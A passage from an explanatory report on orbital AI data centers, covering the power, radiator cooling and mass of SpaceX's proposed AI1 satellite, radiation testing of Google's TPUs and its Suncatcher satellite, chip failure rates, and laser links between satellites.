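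Musk's argument is stronger for the very long run. He told Patel that AI "can't scale very much on Earth" and agreed that he was talking about terawatts. One terawatt is twice the electricity the United States uses on average and about nine times what the IEA expects all data centers to use in 2030. There would still be enough land for the solar panels at that scale, but heating, land use and public opposition would become serious problems if demand kept multiplying.

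Data centers in orbit cannot fill the gap Musk predicts for 2027, because that would take 100,000 to 125,000 AI1 satellites and SpaceX does not expect to start deploying them until 2028 at the earliest. Jeff Thornburg, who led development of SpaceX's Raptor engine, calls solar-powered computing in orbit "a no-brainer". But in *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space* (Goldman, 2026), he expects at least three to five years to pass before anything works properly, and mass production to start only after 2030.

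SpaceX argues that computing capacity could eventually grow faster in orbit than on the ground. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), it told the FCC, which licenses satellites' use of radio, that Starship could carry millions of tons a year once it was "launching at rate". Satellites don't need a utility connection or gas turbines, and they avoid local opposition. But they need the same chips as data centers on the ground, and the IEA lists memory and advanced chip packaging among the bottlenecks, alongside turbines and power lines. If satellites arrive in large numbers in the 2030s, they will compete with data centers supplied by the power plants and transmission lines that companies are ordering now, and faster deployment alone may no longer be enough to win customers.

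## How one satellite would power and cool its chips

A satellite needs no utility connection, but it must carry its own power plant and cooling system. SpaceX has published enough figures about AI1 to check both against basic physics.

### AI1's published figures

Musk and Ian Dahl, SpaceX's director of satellite engineering, first announced AI1's size and power in a promotional video in June 2026, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). The figures below come from SpaceX's *STARMIND* web page, Quartz (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*.

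| Feature | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Span when unfolded | 70 m, slightly more than a Boeing 747 |
| Height when unfolded | 20 m |
| Power for the chips | 120 kW average, 150 kW peak |
| Solar array | 150 kW, at 250 watts per square meter |
| Radiators | Up to 110 square meters |
| Power per ton of satellite | 70 kW |
| Altitude | About 600 km |

Musk compared AI1 to one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a cabinet of 72 GPUs that work as a single computer. Such a rack draws about 140 kilowatts on the ground. AI1's average power supply is 86 percent of that, so it could run a rack at full power only in bursts.

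Newer chips will need at least as much power. On December 1, Nvidia and SpaceX announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer for orbit with 72 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Nvidia hopes to make it a third the weight and size of the ground version, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). The computer will go into Starmind satellites, according to Wall's *The heart of Starmind* (2026). One Rubin GPU draws at most 1.8 kilowatts, according to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026). At that rate, all 72 would need about 130 kilowatts, not counting the computer's other processors. SpaceX would have to run them below full power or build a more powerful satellite than AI1. Nvidia supplies only the computer and leaves the solar arrays and cooling to its partners.

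SpaceX does not state AI1's mass. At 70 kilowatts per ton, the satellite would weigh 2.1 tons if SpaceX is counting peak power, or 1.7 tons if it is counting average power. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt for a complete satellite of this kind, or 4.1 to 7.1 tons for 120 kilowatts. SpaceX is therefore promising a satellite with roughly a quarter to half the mass Turyshev expects.

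AI1 might reach 70 kilowatts per ton, but only if nearly every part is about as light as anything that has flown, so the figure is best treated as a target. Turyshev gives a range of 30 to 165 watts per kilogram for spacecraft solar arrays. At the top of that range, AI1's array would weigh 0.9 tons. Radiators weigh 2 to 10 kilograms per square meter, so 110 square meters would add at least 0.2 tons. That would leave at most about a ton for the computer, batteries, thrusters and frame. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks weigh more than a ton on the ground, which helps to explain why the company wants to cut the weight by two-thirds.

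SpaceX's specifications also leave out the radiator temperature, the battery size, the type of solar cell and the satellite's intended lifespan. The radiator temperature and battery size determine whether the chips can run at 120 kilowatts all year.

### Solar power in orbit

At Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight carries about 1,361 watts per square meter. A panel in the right orbit can receive nearly all of that almost continuously. Averaged over a year, level ground receives about 170 watts per square meter in a place like New York and about 250 in the deserts of the American Southwest.

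These two averages are enough to explain why Google puts the advantage of orbit at up to eight times and Musk at five:

- 1,361 ÷ 170 = 8.0
- 1,361 ÷ 250 = 5.4

The lower ratio is fairer for data centers because a company can choose a sunny site for the solar farm that powers them. It is also consistent with Dwarkesh Patel's assumption that a panel on land averages a quarter of its maximum output. Manufacturers rate panels under 1,000 watts of sunlight per square meter, so a quarter of the maximum corresponds to an average of 250 watts of sunlight per square meter. Panels that turn to follow the Sun produce more, which would bring the ratio below five in the best deserts.

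Solar cells that turn 25 percent of sunlight into electricity produce 340 watts per square meter in orbit, so 150 kilowatts would take about 440 square meters, roughly the area of a basketball court. SpaceX's figure of 250 watts per square meter implies a larger array of 600 square meters and an efficiency of 18 percent. That larger array would receive about 820 kilowatts of sunlight to produce 150 kilowatts of electricity.

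SpaceX may have chosen silicon cells because they are cheap. Gaalema and colleagues estimate the same 18 percent for Starlink V3, SpaceX's next generation of internet satellites, and AI1 uses much of V3's technology. The newest solar arrays on the International Space Station reach about 31 percent, but their cells cost far more. Or SpaceX's figure may already include some of the losses that make a real array larger than 440 square meters.

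According to Turyshev, the wiring and electronics between the panels and the chips lose 5 to 12 percent of the power. Radiation, temperature swings and contamination also wear down the cells, which by the end of a mission produce 75 to 95 percent of their original power. If both losses fall in the middle of their ranges, the array would have to grow from 440 to about 570 square meters.

Eclipses are a further problem, even in a dawn-dusk orbit. Because Earth's axis is tilted, the orbit does not stay exactly side-on to the Sun all year, and around one of the two solstices it leans far enough for the satellite to pass through Earth's shadow. Turyshev gives a standard formula for the share of each lap that a satellite spends there:

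share in shadow = (1/π) × arccos(√(1 − (R/r)²) / cos β)

Here R is Earth's radius, r is the satellite's distance from Earth's center, and β is the angle between the Sun's direction and the plane of the orbit, with the arccosine in radians. At 600 kilometers, R/r is 0.914, and β falls to about 59 degrees at the worst solstice. The formula then gives 0.21, or about 20 minutes of a 97-minute orbit. Eclipses would occur on every orbit for about three months a year, so AI1 would not quite have the "continuous solar power" that SpaceX advertises.

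Running the chips at 120 kilowatts through a 20-minute eclipse takes about 40 kilowatt-hours of stored energy. By Turyshev's figures, the batteries could weigh from 0.2 to 1.3 tons. The range is wide because batteries that go through thousands of cycles last longer if they never discharge deeply, but keeping the discharge shallow means launching more of them. The solar array would also need to produce about 30 percent more power during the eclipse season to recharge them.

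SpaceX could instead slow the chips down in the shadow. The satellite would spend only about 4 percent of the year there, so it would lose little computing and save a good deal of mass. Customers would notice the slowdowns unless other satellites took over the work.

The pumps, lasers and thrusters draw power from the same 150-kilowatt array as the chips. The chips' average load leaves 30 kilowatts for everything else, which seems reasonable, but their peak load uses all 150, so AI1 would probably need its batteries during peaks. Turyshev's base case calls for about 680 square meters of new panels to supply 120 kilowatts to the chips, not much more than the 600 that SpaceX's numbers imply. The array's size is believable, but its weight is more doubtful.

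### Losing heat in a vacuum

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. In *Inconvenient science* (2026), Bruce Simpson, a technology commentator in New Zealand, compares a satellite trying to lose that heat to a vacuum flask, which keeps coffee hot because the gap between its walls has almost no air to carry heat across. Space is cold, but a vacuum also surrounds the satellite, so it can lose only as much heat as its radiators give off.

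The amount of heat each face of a radiator gives off follows a simple law:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the area of the face in square meters, and T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates, with 1 as the maximum. The physical constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.

At 300 K (27°C) and an emissivity of 0.9, a flat panel radiates 413 watts per square meter from each face, or 827 from both, so an ideal radiator for 120 kilowatts would need about 145 square meters of panel. It needs no extra area for the sunlight that the solar array fails to convert, because the array radiates that heat from its own surfaces.

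The heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so one that is 10 percent hotter in kelvins gives off 46 percent more heat. But a radiator also absorbs heat. Figures from Gaalema and colleagues imply that at 600 kilometers, Earth's infrared glow adds about 34 watts per square meter to a face that points directly away from the Sun. In direct sunlight, even a white coating that absorbs only a fifth of the light would take in about 270 watts per square meter. The table gives the panel area needed to shed 120 kilowatts in each case.

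| Radiator temperature | No absorbed heat | Earth's infrared on both faces | Earth's infrared, plus full sunlight on one face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27°C (300 K) | 145 m² | 158 m² | 247 m² |
| 47°C (320 K) | 112 m² | 120 m² | 164 m² |
| 67°C (340 K) | 88 m² | 93 m² | 117 m² |
| 87°C (360 K) | 70 m² | 73 m² | 87 m² |

A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit can keep its radiators edge-on to the Sun, so most direct sunlight misses them. Sunlight reflected from Earth would still add a little heat.

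SpaceX does not say whether its 110 square meters counts one face of the radiators or both. If it counts both, the radiators would have to run at about 110°C to shed 120 kilowatts, which is above the 105°C limit for Nvidia's chips. The figure must therefore count one face, so the radiators have 220 square meters of radiating surface. With Earth's infrared included, they would shed 120 kilowatts at about 53°C. If pumps, lasers and other electronics add 10 percent to the heat, they would run at about 61°C.

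Chips can only just tolerate this. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Rubin GPUs must slow down once their coolant is warmer than about 60°C. AI1 would be at that limit under its average load. Its radiators would reach nearly 80°C if the chips drew 150 kilowatts for long, so SpaceX could probably allow such peaks only until the coolant warms up. The 60°C limit is approximate because Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated it from a single operating point that Nvidia has published.

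Warm chips also waste electricity. By the same estimate, producing a token (the short piece of text a language model generates at each step) takes 29 percent more energy with coolant at 60°C than at 45°C. At 85°C the chips would run 43 percent slower than at 45°C. A small, hot radiator saves weight, but the satellite then needs more solar panels to do the same computing.

In August Musk mocked critics who say cooling makes orbital AI impossible. The arithmetic supports him on this point, since a radiator of the size SpaceX describes can shed roughly the heat AI1 would produce. But the margin is thin. Turyshev's base case requires 300 square meters of radiating surface for 120 kilowatts, about a third more area than AI1 would have.

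Skeptics often point to the International Space Station, whose main cooling system sheds only about 70 kilowatts from 422 square meters of radiator, according to Tom's Hardware. AI1 would need to shed more than six times as much heat per square meter. Part of the difference is that the station's radiators cool a cabin for people, so they run not far above freezing. At that temperature, a surface gives off about half as much heat as at 53°C. The station also sheds far less heat than an ideal radiator would at the same temperature, because its radiators absorb some heat, have partly blocked views of space and include spare capacity. AI1's design leaves much less room for such losses.

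SpaceX says its satellites will need a tenth as much power for cooling as data centers on the ground, because they have no chillers, cooling towers or fans. This is plausible, since only a radiator's pumps use electricity. But the radiators are large, fragile panels that have to be launched.

### Pumps, leaks and meteoroids

AI1 would move its heat with liquid. In such a system, coolant runs through metal plates pressed against the chips, warms up, and flows through tubes in the radiator panels, where it cools before a pump sends it back. The panels have to fold up for launch, so the liquid must also pass through joints that bend once and then stay sealed for years.

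If a cooling pump stops, the chips overheat within minutes unless they shut down. If a tube leaks, the coolant escapes into space and nobody can replace it. Astronauts on the International Space Station replaced failed ammonia pumps in 2010 and 2013, but SpaceX cannot send a crew to each of a million satellites.

Radiators are especially exposed because they have to be large and face open space. At orbital speed, a meteoroid or piece of debris the size of a grain of sand can pierce a thin wall. Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* reported in July that SpaceX would address this risk with redundant pumped loops and built-in shielding. With more than one loop, the satellite could keep running after a puncture. If a leak disabled half the radiator area, the rest could shed half as much heat as before at the same temperature, so the chips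 would have to slow down.

Shielding radiators against punctures adds mass. Turyshev's range of 2 to 10 kilograms per square meter includes this protection and the radiators' structure, so AI1's radiators could weigh from 0.2 to 1.1 tons. The upper figure is at least half of what the whole satellite should weigh. SpaceX has not said how many punctures it expects or how much cooling should remain after several years, which makes its target of 70 kilowatts per ton hard to judge. A light radiator would help meet the target at launch but might leave the satellite with less computing power later.

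GeekRadar notes that Nvidia's advertised speed for Kyber Galaxy is a peak figure and that Nvidia has given no result for sustained performance on a working satellite. Even with plenty of electricity, a satellite may have to slow its chips if it cannot keep shedding their heat.

### Building the chips into the solar panels

Gaalema and colleagues, at the University of Austin, propose a design without pumps. Their satellite would consist of about 16,000 square panels, each 1.7 meters on a side, with solar cells on the front, chips in the middle and a radiator on the back. AI1, by contrast, has a separate solar array, computer and radiators. Each panel in the proposed design would supply 1 kilowatt to its own chips, so no heat or high power would have to travel far.

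A vapor chamber, a flat, sealed box containing a little water at low pressure, would spread the heat across each panel. Heat from the chips evaporates the water at one spot, the vapor moves to cooler parts of the box and condenses, and a wick draws the liquid back. The outer wall of the box is an aluminum sheet that serves as the radiator.

Because this radiator is as large as the solar array, it can run fairly cool even though only its back face radiates. Per square meter, the chips produce 367 watts of heat, the solar cells leak 80 watts to the back, and Earth's infrared adds 12. The total is about 460 watts, which a surface at 35°C with an emissivity of 0.9 can radiate. The chips would stay at about 41°C, compared with 85 to 90°C under Nvidia's usual liquid cooling. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that the chips could run 27 percent faster than chips cooled by a separate radiator at 60°C,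 and use about a quarter less energy per token.

The design's main attraction is its low mass. The radiator also supports the solar cells, so the array needs no separate frame.

| Part of the panel | Mass per square meter |
|---|---|
| Solar cells, cover and power wiring | 0.52 kg |
| Chips, radiation shielding and data wiring | 0.23 kg |
| Vapor chamber, radiator and structure | 2.40 kg |
| Total | 3.15 kg |

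The newest solar arrays on the International Space Station weigh about 6 kilograms per square meter without any chips or radiator. The proposed satellite would have 45,000 square meters of panels in a strip 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long. With its central hub and control equipment, it would weigh about 149 tons, and SpaceX could put it in orbit with a single launch of one of the larger Starship versions it plans. It would supply its chips with about 16 megawatts, roughly as much as 130 AI1 satellites.

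This works out to 112 kilowatts per ton, 60 percent more than SpaceX gives for AI1. SpaceX needs a similar improvement to meet its goal of launching 100 gigawatts a year in a million tons of satellites, which requires 100 kilowatts per ton. A satellite with AI1's average power would weigh about 1.1 tons at the proposed ratio.

But the radiator accounts for three-quarters of the panel's mass. Separate radiators in a conventional design need only 27 to 41 percent of the solar array's area, by the same paper's estimates, because they run hotter and radiate from both faces. The integrated panel is therefore lighter only if engineers can build vapor chambers as thin and light as the paper assumes.

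Nobody has built one of these satellites, and the design depends on several new parts. The solar cells combine thin silicon with perovskite, a newer light-absorbing material, and still need testing against radiation in orbit. The chips would be custom-made. Gaalema and colleagues say keeping the strip flat is their most urgent structural problem, because they have not yet analyzed how the 1,100-meter arms would bend and twist.

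Eclipses may be a problem too. The paper assumes that a dawn-dusk orbit at 1,000 kilometers has none, but Turyshev's formula gives eclipses of up to 13 minutes per orbit near one solstice. The panel masses suggest that a panel without power would cool from 35°C to freezing in roughly five minutes, and the water inside could then turn to ice. Batteries or a higher orbit would solve this but add some mass. The designers might also find a way to let the water freeze safely.

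The design would probably tolerate punctures better than AI1. Its outer aluminum wall is only a quarter of a millimeter thick, so small meteoroids would occasionally pierce it. Each hole would disable one of the 16,000 panels, and the satellite could send that panel's work to the others. A leak in one of AI1's pumped loops could cut a large share of its cooling at once.

### Musk's comparison with Starlink

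Musk considers AI1 simpler than the internet satellites SpaceX already makes, because it does not need their complicated antennas. In the June video, he said "the easier one to design for is the AI satellite", Quartz reported. He also said that "there is not some magic that is necessary", according to The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit*. When asked about heat in March, he pointed to SpaceX's fleet of more than 10,000 Starlink satellites.

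Musk is right that AI1 needs no new physics and has fewer kinds of parts. The Decoder says that SpaceX already knows how to build most of those parts, and that a single satellite running trained AI models could work fairly soon.

His comparison is weaker on heat. SpaceX has cooled many small loads in orbit, but its Starlink satellites there now use only a small fraction of AI1's power, so they don't show that it can cool a large one. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that even Starlink V3 would have an array of only about 60 kilowatts, or two-fifths of AI1's. AI1 could have fewer kinds of parts than a Starlink satellite and still be harder to build, because its cooling system would have to remove much more heat.

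Engineers outside SpaceX tend to treat cooling as one of the hardest parts of the design. Turyshev writes that cooling limits a satellite's shape, mass and reliability and is "not a secondary packaging detail". In a July column for the trade magazine Via Satellite, *Thermodynamics Does Not Care About Your Form Factor* (2026), Bianca Cefalo complains that spacecraft teams usually address heat late. Neither is responding directly to Musk's remark about Starlink. In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's best engineers were still working on how to cool its chips in space, according to ITdaily's *Nvidia wants to launch Vera Rubin into space*. Like AI1, the design Nvidia announced in December uses a liquid loop and folding radiators.

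Notebookcheck reported in July that SpaceX planned to fly the first AI1 prototypes in early 2027, although people who attended the company's investor presentations in June had mentioned demonstrations in late 2027. The most useful result will be how much power the chips can draw for weeks at a time, through an eclipse season, without overheating. The flights will also test whether the chips keep working under radiation, a problem that a larger radiator or more solar panels can't solve.

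## Whether AI chips work in orbit, and Google's test satellite

Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field shield computers on the ground from most space radiation. A satellite in low Earth orbit has no air above it, so fast protons and cosmic rays hit it constantly. The magnetic field protects it least near the poles, which a dawn-dusk orbit crosses on every lap, and over the South Atlantic, where a belt of trapped protons comes closest to Earth.

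### What radiation does to a chip

Some of the damage builds up slowly, as radiation leaves electric charge in a chip's thin insulating layers. The charge makes transistors leak current or switch at the wrong voltage, until the chip stops working. Engineers measure the total radiation dose a chip absorbs in rads. One rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram of material, here silicon.

A single particle can also flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. This does no lasting damage to the chip, but the chip continues computing with a wrong number. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. AI chips often store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. If a particle flips the last bit of the number 0.5, the result is about 0.504. If it flips the highest bit of the exponent, the result is about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

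A latch-up is rarer and more dangerous. Chips contain unintended paths between the power supply and ground that normally carry no current. A particle can switch one of them on, and current then surges through the chip until something cuts the power. If a protective circuit does this fast enough, the chip survives and can restart. Otherwise, the chip may burn out.

Memory is often the part most vulnerable to radiation because it stores a huge number of bits for a long time, each as a tiny amount of charge. An error in a model's stored numbers can affect every answer until the computer corrects it or reloads the model, while an error in the middle of a calculation usually disappears when the calculation ends.

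In the February interview, Musk told Dwarkesh Patel that a few flipped bits do not matter in a model with trillions of numbers. That is mostly true of the numbers, although the example above shows that an unlucky flip can do a lot of damage. It is less true of the software that runs the model. According to *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), radiation can also corrupt drivers, operating systems and the records that show where data is stored, and one wrong bit there can crash the whole computer.

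### How a satellite can protect its chips

Shielding helps most against gradual damage. Ten millimeters of aluminum, which weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, stops most electrons and slower protons. But a proton with an energy of 67 million electronvolts can travel through about 18 millimeters of aluminum.

Error correction repairs many of the flipped bits. The memory stores a few check bits with each block of data, typically enough to repair one wrong bit and to detect two. The computer also reads through its memory at regular intervals to repair single errors before a second occurs in the same block.

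Errors in the processor itself are harder to catch. A computer can do a calculation three times and take the majority answer, but this triples the power used, so designers reserve the method for critical jobs such as steering the satellite. AI models allow a check that uses less power, because most of their work is multiplying tables of numbers. The computer adds up each column of the first table and puts the sums in an extra row at the bottom. After the multiplication, the bottom row of the result should equal the sum of the rows above it, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the computer repeats the multiplication.

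Manufacturers also make radiation-hardened chips, and Starlink satellites use some. But these cost more, run slower and lag several generations behind ordinary chips, and *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for affordable AI in orbit. The alternative is to fly the same AI chips that data centers use and handle errors when they occur.

### Google's proton-beam test

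In November 2025, Google published the first radiation test of this kind of AI chip. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes putting a Trillium, Google's sixth-generation TPU, and its server in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The chip could run at full power in the beam, and the team ran memory tests, arithmetic and a working AI model on it.

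A chip shielded by the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum should absorb about 150 rads a year in a dawn-dusk orbit, or 750 over a five-year mission. The TPU's high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips beside the processor, first behaved irregularly after 2,000 rads, almost three times the five-year dose. The other tests ran correctly up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose any chip received and 20 times the five-year dose.

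Slow damage therefore looks like a minor problem over five years in orbit, but sudden errors are much more frequent. The table converts the error rates in the beam into times between errors at 150 rads a year.

| Error | Dose per error | Average wait in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent wrong result in a TPU running an AI model | 17 rads | 6 weeks |
| TPU memory error that correction cannot repair | 44 rads | 3.5 months |
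| Crash or restart caused by the server's memory | 400 rads | 2.7 years |
| Crash or restart caused by the server's processor | 450 rads | 3 years |
| Crash of the TPU | 5,000 rads | 33 years |

The silent errors came mainly from the processor and its small, fast built-in memory, so high-bandwidth memory was the weak part only for damage that builds up slowly. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip answering one request a second would make about one silent error in every 3 million answers. They think this is probably acceptable for inference but say the effect on training needs more study.

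Their caution about training is understandable. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips on the ground, and reported in 2024 that unexpected problems interrupted training about every three hours. If the same number of chips in orbit made errors at the TPU's rates, they would have an uncorrectable memory error every nine minutes and a silent error every four. Programs recover from a crash by returning to a saved copy of their work, but a training run that had to do this every nine minutes would make little progress unless it could save and restart very quickly. Silent errors may be worse, because they can end up in the model without anyone noticing.

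Silent errors are much less of a problem for a single satellite used for inference. At the TPU's error rates, a satellite with 72 chips would make one about every 14 hours, and most of these errors would spoil at most one answer.

Google's beam test leaves several questions open. The beam could deliver the five-year dose in 45 seconds at its highest intensity and in about six hours at its lowest, so the chips didn't go through years of heating, cooling and wear. The beam was made of protons, but cosmic rays also include heavier particles, which leave more charge in a chip and are more likely to cause a latch-up. The waiting times in the table assume that a rad in orbit causes as many errors as a rad in the beam, which only a flight can confirm. Because the highest dose went to a single chip, the test could easily have missed a fault that destroys one chip in a hundred each year.

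### Google's satellite in orbit

Google can answer some of these questions with the satellite it launched on October 1. The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator, and Google hopes to operate it for a year, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). Google and Planet tested it before launch in a vacuum chamber that imitates the temperatures of space. Rojas notes that it also had to survive about 10 minutes of intense vibration and acceleration of up to 10 times gravity on the way to orbit. Google now wants to measure how radiation and extreme temperatures in orbit affect the four TPUs.

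The satellite works, but it generates at most 1 kilowatt and can run only one TPU, for about 20 minutes at a time, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*. Stanciuc attributes the limit to power. On the day of the launch, NPR had reported a limit of 15 minutes and attributed it to heat. Both explanations could be true, since the radiators are among the heaviest parts of the satellite and larger ones would have made it more expensive to launch.

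Google spent about three weeks checking the satellite's systems. In the last week of October, engineers sent their first prompt as the satellite passed over a ground station, asking for a haiku about being in space. Gemma 4, a Google model on board, wrote one, and the satellite sent it back while flying over Svalbard in the Arctic. The engineers then asked for limericks and a report from the satellite on its own systems. A Google spokesperson said the satellite was working normally.

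The haiku, announced on October 30, appears to be the latest result Google has published. It shows that at least one TPU survived the launch and can run a model in orbit. Google had not yet done the heat and radiation tests at that point.

Those tests may not produce precise error rates. If one TPU ran for 20 minutes on every orbit for a year, behind the shielding that the Suncatcher paper assumes, it would absorb about 31 rads while running. At the error rate measured in the beam test, it would make about two silent errors. With so few expected, Google could see none, or four or five, by chance. The year's total dose of 150 rads is far below the 2,000 rads at which the memory first showed irregularities. A year with few or no errors would rule out an error rate many times higher than the beam test suggested, but Google would still learn little about how the chip would perform over the rest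 of a five-year mission.

If the chips keep working, Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027. They will generate more power, so they should be able to run more chips or run them for longer. Planet says the pair will fly in tandem and exchange data at high speed, which would test the laser links that Google needs for its planned clusters.

### Earlier flights

Engineers have flown ordinary computers in space for years, though rarely powerful ones. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter used off-the-shelf hardware on Mars. In 2020 the European Space Agency launched ΦSat-1, a small satellite whose Intel chip ran a neural network to discard cloudy pictures. Hewlett Packard Enterprise kept standard servers on the International Space Station for nearly two years, starting in 2017. The servers still worked when they returned to Earth, but 9 of their 20 solid-state drives had failed.

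In November 2025, Starcloud put the first modern data center chip, an Nvidia H100, into orbit. The company demonstrated one of Google's AI models there, according to NPR, and *Space-CIM* (2026) reports that it trained a small language model with nanoGPT. The flight showed that such a chip can start up and do useful work in space. Google's satellite did the same with a TPU nearly a year later. But training a tiny model on one chip avoids the problems of training a large one across thousands, and a demonstration is much weaker evidence than a year of continuous work would be.

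Starcloud's next satellite, Starcloud-2, will be its first commercial mission. On September 24, the company still planned to launch it in 2026 with a cluster of GPUs and chips for mining Bitcoin, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Bitcoin-bányász műholdat indít a Starcloud* (2026). Its chief executive, Philip Johnston, says mining chips cost a thirtieth as much per kilowatt as Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Mining also suits the high radiation in orbit because it consists of guessing numbers until one fits. An error normally wastes a single guess, and the network checks every winning number. Starcloud's larger aim is AI inference, for which it has raised $250 million from investors including Nvidia, according to Dina's *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (2026).

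China has put more computing satellites in orbit than either American company. In May 2025, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of a planned network of 2,800. Each can do up to 744 trillion operations a second, well under half of what Nvidia advertises for one H100, and carries an AI model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model). The satellites mainly process pictures and measurements taken in space, which avoids sending all the raw data to the ground. This is useful even if computing in orbit is expensive, so the satellites' success would not show that orbit can compete with data centers on Earth.

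None of these flights carried a computer as large as Kyber Galaxy, which SpaceX plans to launch. Kyber Galaxy has 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, and its first launch is due in 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*. If those 36 processors and their memory reacted to radiation as Google's server did, they would cause a crash or restart about every two weeks.

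### Failure without repair

Chips also fail for ordinary reasons. Technicians in Google's data centers replace failed TPUs by hand, which is simple and cheap on Earth. Brandon Lucia, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, told NPR that upkeep in orbit could be 10 or even 100 times more costly and complex.

Meta's training of Llama 3 gives a rough idea of how often chips fail. Over 54 days, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed about 59 percent of them to the GPUs or their memory. If each of those faults hit a different chip, about 10 percent of the chips would develop a fault each year. But many such faults go away after a restart, so the share of chips that fail permanently is probably lower. The table shows the effect of three possible permanent failure rates on a sealed satellite with 72 chips over five years.

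| Chips lost per year | Chips left after 5 years | Average computing over 5 years | Chips to launch so that 72 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 | 98% | 76 |
| 3% | 62 | 93% | 84 |
| 10% | 43 | 78% | 122 |

Even if 10 percent of its chips failed each year, the satellite would do more than three-quarters of the computing it would do without failures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call spare chips the simplest solution, but an operator may not need many. AI1 supplies an average of 120 kilowatts, enough to run at most 66 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs at full power. Losing the first few chips would reduce its computing by almost nothing, because the remaining chips could use their power.

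Musk also replied to Patel that chips tend to fail early, so SpaceX can run them on the ground first and remove the bad ones, and that the remaining chips are quite reliable. Manufacturers have long tested electronics this way, and it should bring the failure rate below Meta's. But ground tests can't catch every failure that launch vibration or years of radiation might cause.

The arithmetic also holds only if chips fail one at a time and the rest keep working. A satellite's chips share pumps, power converters and network switches, and the failure of one of these could disable many or all of the chips at once. Spare chips do not help with a broken pump, so the reliability of the cheap shared parts may matter more than that of the expensive chips. The 72 GPUs in Kyber Galaxy also work as one computer. If a large model is spread across all of them, a single chip failure stops it until software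 redistributes the model across the remaining chips.

### How quickly chips become outdated

A chip that works perfectly for five years will still fall behind newer ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40 percent a year. At that rate, a new chip does more than five times as much computing per watt as a five-year-old one. The H100 was more than three years old when Starcloud launched one.

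A short satellite life is somewhat easier to accept because chips become outdated quickly. Large cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, so a satellite that burned up after five would not take its chips out of use unusually early. Any working chips that SpaceX discarded with its satellites would be several generations old. A fleet that replaced a fifth of its satellites every year would do about half as much computing per watt as one with only the newest chips. The same would be true of a data center on the ground that replaced its servers at that pace.

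The owner of a data center on the ground, however, can install new chips early if they are good enough, and keep the building, the power supply and much of the cooling system. It can also run old chips for longer if new ones are scarce. A satellite operator has to replace the solar array and radiators along with the chips, and pay for another launch. Short satellite lives are therefore acceptable only if the rest of the satellite is cheap compared with its chips.

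## Linking satellites into one computer

Large AI jobs need more chips than one satellite can carry, so which work can move to orbit depends largely on the speed of the connections between chips.

Training is the hardest case. Each machine uses its own share of the training text to compute gradients, the changes to the model's parameters that would improve it. All the machines then average their gradients and update the model, a step they may repeat hundreds of thousands of times.

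### How fast the connections are

In August, Nvidia (2026) said the first Starmind satellite would carry an adapted version of its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. According to Nvidia's specifications, the 72 GPUs in the ground version can exchange 216 terabytes per second with one another, and the rack can exchange 32.4 terabytes per second with the rest of a data center. The table halves these totals, which count both directions, and converts them to terabits (Tb), at eight terabits per terabyte.

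The Starlink V3 figures come from Converge Digest's *Starlink V3 Boosts Per-Satellite Downlink Capacity to 1 Tbps* (2026). The V2 Mini figure comes from New Space Economy. Starcloud will buy smaller lasers from SpaceX, according to Converge Digest's *Starcloud Taps SpaceX Starlink Laser Links for Orbital Data Centers*. The other figures come from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues.

| Connection | Data rate |
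|---|---|
| Among the 72 GPUs in a rack | 864 Tb/s |
| From one rack to others on the ground | 130 Tb/s |
| Google's target for one laser link | About 10 Tb/s |
| Google's laser link in the laboratory | 0.8 Tb/s |
| One Starlink V3 laser | 0.4 Tb/s |
| One Starlink V2 Mini laser | Up to 0.2 Tb/s |
| One Starcloud laser | Up to 0.025 Tb/s |
| Starlink V3 satellite to and from users | 1 Tb/s down, 0.16 Tb/s up |
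| NASA's 2023 laser link from orbit to ground | 0.2 Tb/s |

Each V3 satellite has six lasers that together carry 2.4 Tb/s, about a fiftieth of the bandwidth between a single rack and its neighbors in a data center on the ground.

### Google's cluster of 81 satellites

Google proposes flying satellites very close together. Its example cluster has 81 satellites within a radius of 1 kilometer, at an altitude of 650 kilometers. The distance between neighbors varies from about 100 to 200 meters.

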